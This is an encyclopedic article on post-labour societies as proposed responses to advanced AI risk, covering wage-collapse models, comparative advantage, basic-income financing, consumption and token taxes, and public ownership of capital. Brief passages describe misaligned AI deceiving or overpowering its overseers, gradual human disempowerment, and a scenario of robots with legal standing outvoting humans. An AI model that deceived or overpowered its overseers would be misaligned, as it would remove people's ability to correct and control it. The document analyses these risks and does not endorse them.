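# Post-labour societies as a response to advanced AI risk, and the second-order effects of proposing them

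## What is a post-labour society, and why would it bear on AI risk?

A post-labour society is one in which most people's income, social status and political influence no longer depend on selling their work. No such society exists. Economists and political theorists have discussed the idea for about a century, and interest in it revived in the 2020s with the prospect of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Many writers call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve artificial superintelligence (ASI) for systems far beyond human ability.

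Most writing on the subject asks how people would live if nobody needed to hire them. A few writers also propose reorganising society to reduce AI risk. *Proposal for a Post-Labor Societal Structure to Mitigate ASI Risks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, blames capitalist incentives for development races and failures of coordination, and sketches a society built on games and reputation instead. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument for a post-growth economy, which would no longer aim to increase output. It argues that social and environmental benefit would drive AI development in such an economy, and that the risks would "likely be much less". Nobody has observed an AI industry in either kind of economy, so both claims rest on reasoning about incentives.

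The proposals range from forum posts to bills in legislatures. In the LessWrong post, the pseudonymous Beyond Singularity asked readers to examine its assumptions, effects on incentives and possible second-order effects. Second-order effects arise when people, firms, states or AI systems respond to a measure or to the expectation of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives an example from automation. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to train them, so human skill declines before the machines arrive. A believable promise of income without work might similarly discourage learning and training years before the first payment.

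### Not unemployment, leisure or abundance

Losing a job and not needing one are different conditions. Economists count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for one and are looking for one. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who do not work, found that involuntary job loss does lasting harm to life satisfaction and health, while most people who retire by choice do well. Unemployed people who reach retirement age can even become happier when their income and daily routine stay the same and only what others expect of them changes. A post-labour society would have to extend that change of expectation to people of thirty, and the research offers no direct precedent for this because retirees have usually had a career first.

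Mass unemployment could also make AI more dangerous. *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, a forum essay, argues that a government would need working institutions to respond to a harmful AI system, and that a long depression with collapsing wages and civil unrest would leave it without them. The essay recommends measuring labour participation rather than the unemployment rate, which excludes people who have stopped looking for work. But participation would be low in both a post-labour society and a ruined one, so telling them apart would also require checking whether people without jobs still had money, respect and a say in decisions.

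Shorter hours are a milder change. Someone who works fifteen hours a week still lives on a wage, pays tax on it and can go on strike.

Material abundance means that a lot is produced, but it doesn't determine who receives it. In *What do I mean when I say "Post-Labor Economics" anyways?*, the online writer daveshap (David Shapiro) chose "post-labour" over "post-scarcity" because some things, such as land in Malibu, stay scarce however cheap work becomes. By his figures, labour makes up 30% to 50% of the cost of building a house, so robot builders would make houses cheaper but not free. In the reverse case, which is worse, automated factories could produce plenty of everything while most people had no wage and no other claim on any of it.

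### A century of the idea

Discussions of post-labour societies usually start with *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930). Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He warned that people would find ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he thought this "technological unemployment" would be temporary. He expected a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. He worried that people bred to strive would lack purpose and suffer a general "nervous breakdown", and he noted that the need to feel superior to one's neighbours might never be satisfied.

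Developed countries had become roughly as rich as Keynes expected, but working hours had not fallen as he predicted, and people with jobs still worked about 40 hours a week on average (Project Syndicate, 2014). Today's proposals respond to a scenario in which work ends for a different reason than growing wealth, because employers stop needing people, whether or not people want more leisure.

Later writers treated the end of work as either a forecast or a goal. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin, an American economist, predicted that information technology would eliminate tens of millions of jobs. The theorist Kathi Weeks attacked the work ethic in 2011, and in 2015 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for automation, shorter hours and a basic income as a political programme. The label "post-labour economics" dates from the 2020s. Dehouche (2025) reviews 62 sources on the field in *Post-Labor Economics*,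 which has not been peer-reviewed. Dehouche describes the field as starting from the premise that human labour could largely disappear, whereas traditional labour economics studies how workers move between sectors. Dehouche also reports critics who reject the premise, including scholars who think outsiders underestimate the tacit knowledge in apparently routine jobs.

### What work does now

In present-day societies, work gives people income, bargaining power, purpose and skill, and it also funds the state. A post-labour design has to replace each of these functions.

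Pay is the most visible thing people get from work. Economists distinguish labour, which is human work, from capital, which is the produced things used in production (factories, data centres, software) and ownership claims on them. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work; most of the rest goes to owners of capital and land. Kulveit and colleagues put the US labour share at around 60% and say it has stayed near that level for over a century. If it fell to 10%, half of the country's income would move from workers to owners, unless some tax, dividend or shareholding brought it back.

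Writers disagree about what would follow. daveshap expects a spiral in which automated firms produce more and more for customers who no longer have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps growing while an increasing share of its activity serves AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure. The difference matters for policy because businesses facing falling demand would have their own reasons to want the public to have money, but might have none in the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

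Governments depend on wages too. Taxes on labour, including social contributions, made up 51.5% of tax revenue in the European Union in 2024 (European Commission, 2026). Consumption taxes, which people presumably pay largely from wages, made up 26.8%, and capital taxes 21.6%. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income tax alone supplies almost a quarter of tax revenue on average, though some of it falls on capital income and pensions (OECD, 2025). If workers lost their wages, governments would lose revenue just as they had to support those workers.

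Bargaining power is harder to see because most of it does not come from legislation. Workers can strike, and governments need people to staff offices, pay taxes voluntarily and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that this need pushed rulers towards public schooling and wider political rights. They call the effect implicit alignment, meaning that institutions serve people's wants partly because they cannot run without people. Voting and consumer choice are forms of explicit alignment. If AI could do the work, implicit alignment would weaken while elections went on as before. Cash payments would not restore people's bargaining power, because those who live on the payments have nothing to withhold from whoever provides them.

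The social psychologist Marie Jahoda listed five benefits that employment provides as a by-product: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. David Fryer argued instead that unemployment harms people mainly through lost income, since people short of money cannot plan their lives. Chan and colleagues cite an Australian study of unemployed people that supported both accounts. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, but status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a payment such as a basic income replaces only the wage. There is also evidence that retirement causes some loss of cognitive ability. Loss of skill matters for AI risk because people who can no longer run hospitals or farms without AI would find it hard to switch the AI off.

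### Three relationships and their dangers

If a post-labour society reduced AI risk, it would do so by changing what people, institutions and perhaps machines have reason to do. The proposals concern three relationships, each with its own danger.

Developers and states are in a race when they compete and cut safety because they fear that another will reach advanced AI first. *Proposal for a Post-Labor Societal Structure to Mitigate ASI Risks* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, because all of them would be safer if all slowed down, yet each gains by pressing on while the others wait. Their haste makes it more likely that someone will release misaligned AI, a system whose goals differ from those its makers or society intended. The hope is that if profit matters less in a post-labour society, developers and states will gain less by winning. This reasoning fits companies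 better than states, because the LessWrong proposal itself lists geopolitical influence alongside profit as a motive, and paying citizens an income at home does not obviously weaken that motive.

The danger in the relationship between those who own or govern AI and everyone else is that the majority loses power. A few people could seize power deliberately, or most people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, a process called gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms that such gradual scenarios assume. Proposals to address the danger try to give people a claim on income or a share of control that does not depend on anyone needing their work.

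Between people and AI systems, the danger is the more familiar one of takeover, in which a misaligned system deceives or overpowers the people in charge of it. The hope is that an AI system that benefits from the existing order has less reason to overturn it. The LessWrong proposal adds that a superintelligence would find a society with clear roles and rules easier to understand, and so would be less likely to miscalculate. It also assumes that engineers have already solved enough of the technical problem to prevent open hostility. That is a large assumption, because it rules out much of the danger without any help from the new society.

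### Four kinds of proposal

The proposals fall into four kinds, according to what they would give and to whom.

| Kind | What it would do | Function of work it chiefly replaces | Relationship it chiefly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Pay everyone a universal basic income (UBI): regular cash, with no test of need and no duty to work | Pay | Owners or governments and everyone else |
| Ownership | Give people a stake in automated production, through a public wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund that pays or spends its returns for citizens) or personal shares | Pay, possibly state revenue and some bargaining power | Owners or governments and everyone else |
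| Status | Organise society around games and reputation, so that people strive for recognition instead of money | Purpose and skill | Developers and states that race |
| Legal standing | Let AI systems hold property, make contracts or bring claims in court | None | People and AI systems |

Most designs mix these. The LessWrong proposal puts a UBI underneath its status economy, so that nobody has to take part in that economy to meet their basic needs. daveshap also begins with a UBI but thinks that alone it would leave people as passive dependants of a state or company. He wants them to use it as seed money, with AI advisers helping them buy digital tokens that represent part-ownership of anything from a coffee shop to a solar array. He argues that people need economic agency, the ability to direct resources as well as consume them. Small stakes probably wouldn't give them much of it, since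 a person with a handful of shares in a large company today receives a dividend but has almost no influence.

Ownership proposals also differ over who the owner should be. Dehouche sets out a spectrum that includes state ownership with a dividend for every citizen, cooperatives, community trusts and designs that anyone may use. Writers often cite Alaska, which pays residents a dividend from an oil fund, as a precedent. It shows that a government can share the returns on an asset among its residents, but Alaskans still work, so it doesn't show how a society fares when most people have no other income.

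Unlike the other proposals, legal standing for AI systems offers people nothing directly. The argument for it is safety, since a system that can keep what it earns and enforce a bargain may prefer bargaining to force. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which legal standing adds to the danger instead. In 2030, unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons and pledge their earnings to charity. They outcompete people at almost every remaining task and become the main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of the electorate, with little political power even as a bloc. The scenario comes with no probability estimate, but it doesn't require any robot to break a law. The risk depends heavily on which rights legal standing includes. A right to enforce contracts would carry far less of this risk than a right to vote,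 because factories could produce new voters in large numbers.

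## Would advanced AI end the need for human work?

Proposals for a post-labour society assume that advanced AI would leave most people unable to live by selling their work. That could mean that wages fall to zero, that they fall below the cost of living, or that they hold up while the owners of machines collect nearly all the growth. Economists have modelled the question in some detail and distinguish between these outcomes.

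### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. They rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing improves. People must do the tasks above it, and the rest go to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

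The model also assumes that tasks complement each other, so more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. A restaurant that buys ten times as many ovens but keeps the same waiters won't serve ten times as many meals. When machines take over the easier tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their wages rise because their labour is now the scarce part of production. As automation continues, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually those tasks can't absorb everyone, some people have to compete with machines for automated work, and the wage drops to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

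Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of automated work. People stay scarce as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, they stop being scarce when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%.

The table shows output and wages up to that point, calculated from Korinek and Suh's equations with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and zero means not at all.

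| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple, then fall by almost four-fifths while output keeps rising. They stop falling at the return on a unit of capital, which is well above zero. The drop is steeper if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. In Korinek and Suh's own example, with an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon after that fall by about 85%.

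The table holds the amount of capital fixed, which is unrealistic. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and the extra machines make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Beyond that rate, wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse.

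They simulate four futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep growing too. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before the period ends. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse early but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

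The future of wages therefore depends heavily on whether the ranking of tasks has an upper limit. Human brains are finite, which suggests that it does, and in that case no amount of saving and investment can prevent wages from collapsing. If some tasks can never be automated, wages can grow forever, provided that capital grows fast enough. Even then, limited land or minerals could hold wages back. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years in the slow 1% scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automated research could instead raise wages, because better technology makes everyone's work more valuable, and it could restart wage growth after a collapse.

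The usual objection is that technology has always created new jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering was a new occupation, but it consists of tasks such as deciding what you want, writing it down and checking the result. A machine that can do all of those tasks could also do the new job. This reply is sound if machines can do every task, but much weaker if they can do only 95% of them.

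### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts where the previous model ends, assuming that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company.) Computing power is still scarce at any given moment, so when a person does some work, they free some of it for other uses. Restrepo finds that, in the long run, a person's wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power their work saves.

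The principle of comparative advantage, due to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work where it gives up least. Some people conclude from this that there will always be jobs for humans, however good machines get.

Suppose a machine does in one hour the bookkeeping that takes a person ten hours. While machines are scarce, the same machine could earn $200 an hour in drug research. Using it for bookkeeping would therefore cost $20 in forgone earnings for each human hour it replaced, so comparative advantage would let a human bookkeeper charge up to $20 an hour. But high earnings encourage people to build more machines. Once anyone can rent a machine for $5 an hour, machine bookkeeping costs $0.50 for each human hour replaced, and no employer will pay a person more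 than that for the same work.

The average American employee earned $38.10 an hour in November 2026, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026). At $0.50 an hour, someone who needs $40 a day for food and rent would have to work 80 hours a day. Comparative advantage would still hold, since the bookkeeper and the employer would both be better off with the job than without it. But it implies only that some wage exists at which a person is worth hiring, not that the wage is enough to live on.

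Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that any tasks will be left to people alone. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't require. Energy and logistics are bottlenecks in his sense, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. If machines left a bottleneck to people, output there would stay flat while everything else expanded, and adding machines would soon be profitable. In Ricardo's model of trade, machines would be like a very large country that trades with a small one but still makes both goods itself and sets their relative price.

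In the model, the labour share falls towards zero as computing power grows and the number of people doesn't, but the model gives no date. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. With the lower brain figure and eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow some 700,000-fold before human brains made up less than a tenth of the combined total. But comparisons with brains are a poor guide to timing, because a machine may need far less computation than a brain for the same job. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer does a sum in one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

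Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages there. This guarantees less than it seems to, because he is comparing against an economy in which computers do no work, and wages today already benefit from machines. In the table above, wages end exactly where they started and 79% below their peak. That would satisfy the guarantee and still be a disaster for anyone living at the peak.

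The zone also needs land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if people have to compete with the AI economy for them. However, he expects AI to expand their supply, and he calculates that wages and rents together would still rise. Tenants may not benefit, since they pay rent rather than collect it. Other groups could also lose badly, because the result concerns only the total. If computing power is the constraint, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough could suddenly cut the pay of a whole occupation.

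### What could keep people in work

The wage ceiling applies only where buyers accept a machine's work as a substitute, and some may not. Restrepo expects hospitality, live performance and entertainment to stay largely human, but he doubts that people will always put the human touch first. He imagines an AI doctor far better than any human one and asks whether a parent would keep a sick child away from it. Most parents wouldn't, because they want the child to get well. A live football match is different because people pay to watch other people play, so even a better robot team would be a different product.

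Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society keeps for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They doubt that all of these jobs would last, because a robot priest might become good enough to pass for a human one, and people might stop tolerating human judges if AI judges were plainly fairer.

Human-only services could support a lot of people if the economy grew enough. Wages make up about 60% of US income today. In an economy ten times as large, wages could be 6% of income and still add up to the same total. But most people might not get a decent share of it, since audiences tend to concentrate on a few performers.

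Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth in the 20-year scenario. It steps in around year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all it could have produced.

A different argument is that it will take much longer than AI companies expect for machines to do everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest limits the whole. Using US data, they estimate that capital productivity at the level of tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. A summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. Their paper is preliminary,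 and the numbers may change.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Such human steps are weak links, and growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in the weak-links paper this implied output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. He thinks the weight economists give to bottlenecks largely explains why they and AI researchers disagree.

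The weak-links argument is compatible with the wage collapse, because Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are complementary. People who do the last bottleneck tasks can earn a great deal until machines can do those too. The disagreement is about how long that will take, which economic theory can't settle.

### The labour market in late 2026

There is no sign of mass unemployment. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and RTTNews attributes the latest dip in unemployment largely to a smaller labour force. Fewer people are looking for work because of retirements and tighter immigration, so the low rate is weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it looks.

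Hiring was still better than in 2025. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports an average of 86,000 new jobs a month through October, compared with 9,700 the year before. Part of the improvement came from AI, because building data centres created work for builders and factory workers.

Researchers have found the clearest warning among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap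 had been 15% a year earlier, and it came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They also find no widespread job losses.

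Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and goes into sales isn't counted in the exposed occupation or among the unemployed.

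Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites other US and British studies that found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. But in Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs vulnerable to replacement (from 3.2% to 3%), according to a Statistics Canada study reported in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

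AI may be affecting pay instead of employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, find an effect on employment but not on base pay.

Employers report few job cuts due to AI. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian news report, gives the results of an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among firms using AI, 11% had reduced their workforce in the past year and 39% had expanded it. Only 9% of the firms that cut staff said AI was the main reason, or about 1% of all firms using AI. Firms that were already growing may be more likely to adopt AI, so the survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

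None of this rules out a later collapse. Garicano, in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, contrasts low unemployment with a 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the US rate could reach 20% within five years. Those five years aren't over and, more importantly, wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise until automation is far advanced, so the labour market could be healthy in 2026 whether or not a collapse follows.

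### Which premise do the proposals need?

The case for replacing most people's wages with a basic income requires only that wages fall below the cost of living. No proposal requires them to fall to zero, and neither Korinek and Suh nor Restrepo predicts that they will. Someone who needs $40 a day and works eight hours would earn too little to live on once the wage ceiling drops below $5 an hour, long before it reaches $0.50. Cheaper goods would lower this threshold, and more expensive land would raise it. Wages in some occupations could fall below it years before wages in others.

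There is a case for public or personal ownership of capital even if nobody becomes poorer. If the economy grew to ten times its current size and wages fell to 6% of income, workers could earn as much as they do now, while owners of capital received the other 94%. Taxes on work would also apply to a much smaller share of the economy.

The argument about political power depends on owners and governments being able to do without people, which a small labour share doesn't guarantee. In the example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages are already at their lowest when machines can do 95% of tasks, but a strike by all workers would still stop production because the other 5% need people. Once machines can do everything, the same strike would reduce output by only 9%. Strikes would become harder to sustain well before then, since people who had lost better jobs could replace the strikers.

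## What would people live on, and who would pay?

Suppose a government pays everyone the same amount each year and raises the money from the owners of capital. The tax rate it needs depends on three numbers:

Tax rate on capital income = payment per head ÷ (capital's share of output × output per head)

The US economy produces roughly $90,000 per person a year. If capital's share is 40%, owners receive $36,000 of that, and the government would have to tax it at 67% to pay everyone $24,000 a year. If advanced AI doubled output to $180,000 per person and raised capital's share to 80%, owners would receive $144,000 per person, and a 17% tax would be enough.

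On these figures, a basic income that looks unaffordable today would be cheap after automation, but the second calculation keeps the payment at $24,000 while output doubles. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests tying it to output or to the amount of capital. If the payment doubled to $48,000 along with output, the tax rate would be 33%. The paper also notes that giving everyone the same sum leaves the dollar gaps between their incomes unchanged, so only the tax can narrow them.

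### What the formula leaves out

The government would have to fund the payment on top of its other spending. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts US tax revenue at about a quarter of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. In the economy that produces $180,000 a head, a quarter is $45,000, so with the payment the government would need $69,000 a head. If taxes on wages brought in nothing, the rate on capital income would have to be 48%. In the economy that produces $90,000 a head, it would have to be 129%, so the government would still have to tax wages or spending heavily. A basic income could replace some existing benefits, which would lower both rates.

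The formula also treats all capital income as money a government can tax. Some of that income only covers wear and tear on machines, and some is the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, which involves no cash. Multinational companies can also transfer their software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report their profits there. If a government can tax only half of capital income, the rate on that half has to double, to 33% in the richer economy and an impossible 133% in the poorer one.

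Reinvested profits are a harder case. A government could tax the income of a company that spends all its earnings on new data centres, but the tax would slow the growth that made the second economy rich. Also, if most of the $180,000 consists of chips and power stations, people can't live on it until the economy produces more food and housing instead.

### How much of AI's profits could a state collect?

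In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a payment to everyone. The payments would total 11% of GDP, or $12,000 a year for each US adult. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that no new kinds of work appear. The result then depends on the share of AI profits that the state obtains through taxes, shareholdings or fees, which he calls public capture.

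For the United States, Nayebi sets public capture at 14.5%, based on what companies actually pay in federal income tax, and assumes that running costs use up 60% of AI income. AI would then have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as they were with earlier machines. If public capture rose to 33%, that multiple would fall to 3.2. Further increases would lower it by less and less, so he recommends moderate public claims on AI profits over nationalisation.

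But his own numbers imply a stricter limit. After costs, 40 cents remain of each dollar that AI earns, and a state that captures 14.5% of that gets 5.8 cents. Even if AI earned all of GDP, the state would collect only 5.8% of GDP, about half the target. Better AI could not close that gap unless costs fell or the state took a larger share. At 33% capture, the state gets 13.2 cents, and AI would have to earn 83% of GDP to fund the payment. The state still could not fund the $24,000 payment in the first example, which is 27% of output.

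This makes tax collection and ownership more important than Nayebi's productivity figures suggest, and he already thinks they matter a great deal. His assumption about costs also becomes critical, because the state would get twice as much from the same profits if costs were 20% instead of 60%. He counts safety work as a cost, so a government that relied on AI profits would have less to pay out whenever AI companies spent more on safety, at least until that spending prevented an expensive accident.

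Competition has a similar side effect. New competitors would push prices down, which is good for customers but shrinks the profits the state can tax to fund payments. If a few companies dominate the market, they can charge high prices, which leaves more profit to tax. Nayebi doesn't recommend monopoly, because it also makes users and governments dependent on a few suppliers. He concludes that governments should plan competition policy and redistribution together.

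His model covers one country at a time. Many countries will use AI owned by foreign companies, which may book the profits in their own countries. A country that uses foreign AI could deduct tax from payments before they go abroad, if its tax office can tell which payments are for AI. Otherwise its citizens could lose their wages to AI without their government getting any of the profits.

### Taxing spending instead of wages

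Korinek and Lockwood ask how a government should raise money as work becomes less valuable. They start by showing how little it could get from wages. Let α be capital's share of output, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the government can raise at most 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, 18% when it is 80%, and 5% when it is 95%. Because the government taxes only wages, reaching the maximum would take extreme tax rates, 77% in the first case and 91% in the second.

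They conclude that taxes on consumption should take over, because a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Suppose you have $125 and the tax adds 25% to prices. You can buy $100 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 10% and buy $110 worth next year, so waiting still earns you 10%. If the government instead takes half of your investment income, waiting earns you only 5%, so you have less reason to invest and the economy ends up with fewer machines.

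A consumption tax also reaches people who already own a lot of capital, because they pay it whenever they spend their wealth. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a government could make everyone's consumption almost equal by setting a very high consumption tax and sharing out the revenue. In practice, people would evade the tax or do more for themselves at home, which limits how high it could go. Korinek and Lockwood see a role for taxes on ordinary investment income once consumption taxes reach that limit.

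They calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise all current US tax revenue. People living on a basic income would pay it too. If shops passed on the whole tax, $24,000 would buy about $17,500 worth of goods, and the government would have to pay people $33,000 to give them what $24,000 buys without the tax. The formula at the start of the section avoids this problem by taxing owners directly, but this discourages investment.

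One exception is the kind of capital income economists call rent, which is any return above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, such as the income from unimproved land or a monopoly's extra profit. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, because the investment would be worth making anyway. But rents are hard to recognise. If nine AI companies fail and the tenth makes a fortune, its profits may look like rent, but investors may have backed all ten only because they hoped for a fortune from one.

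Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems do most of the production and use most of the output themselves. Consumption taxes would then raise little, because a machine buying another machine doesn't count as consumption for tax purposes. The government would have to tax the AI systems' capital itself. In a simple version of the problem, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4%. If the capital earned 10% a year, a 4% tax would take two-fifths of its income and leave the rest to grow.

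They advise governments to strengthen consumption taxes now, before wages fall. Governments may not manage it in time. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible change with the creation of the welfare state and the modern income tax, and notes that such reforms sometimes came late.

### A tax on tokens

Some proposals would tax AI more directly. AI companies often charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. The money would go to the country where the customer is, which would help countries without AI companies of their own. Argentina, for example, could tax customers in Argentina even if the model ran in Texas.

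The token tax would apply only to final consumers. Businesses would pay nothing on the tokens they use, in line with Korinek and Lockwood's view that taxing what businesses use in production makes production less efficient. Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But businesses are the ones that replace workers, so a tax that exempts them can't do much to stop this. For example, a phone company that closed its call centre and used AI instead would pay no tax on its tokens.

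A token tax also couldn't pay for a basic income on its own. Giving $24,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $8.2 trillion a year. A 10% tax would raise that much only if consumers spent $82 trillion a year on tokens, more than two and a half times US GDP, which is about $90,000 per person.

Collecting the tax may be difficult. Companies could report fewer tokens than they sold, and some models produce hidden reasoning that neither the customer nor an auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the reported counts against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort it would force companies to open their systems to auditors. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two of these reliably. A tax set as a percentage of the bill seems likely to avoid some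 of these problems, because it could rely on invoices, as sales taxes do.

Companies could also download a free model and run it on their own computers, which involves no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find these companies. Other companies might move to countries with lower taxes or raise their prices, which could leave some people unable to afford AI. Small countries would also risk retaliation. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. A group of countries with a large market, such as the European Union, would be in a stronger position.

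One argument for taxing tokens rather than computation is that engineers keep finding ways to produce the same text with less computing, which would reduce revenue from a computation tax. Revenue from a percentage tax on tokens would also fall, though, if the company passed the savings on to its customers. Korinek and Lockwood object that taxes on computing hardware and robots make investment more expensive, so they would mostly save these taxes for the stage when AI systems use most of what the economy produces.

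### Owning a share

A government could own capital instead of taxing it. A 17% tax on all capital income raises as much as owning 17% of all capital and spending the entire return, so in the richer economy either would pay for the $24,000. Owning shares also gives the government votes in companies, which a tax does not. A determined government could sell off a large fund, but that takes longer than cutting a tax, which a legislature can do in its next budget.

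Korinek and Lockwood describe public shareholding as insurance. If AI earns less than expected, the shares earn little, but most people still have wages. If AI replaces workers, the shares should become more valuable just as tax revenue from wages disappears. This works best if the government gets the shares early, before their price reflects how much AI will earn. Universal Basic Capital would instead give shares to individuals, but people short of money might sell theirs too soon, which a public fund would prevent.

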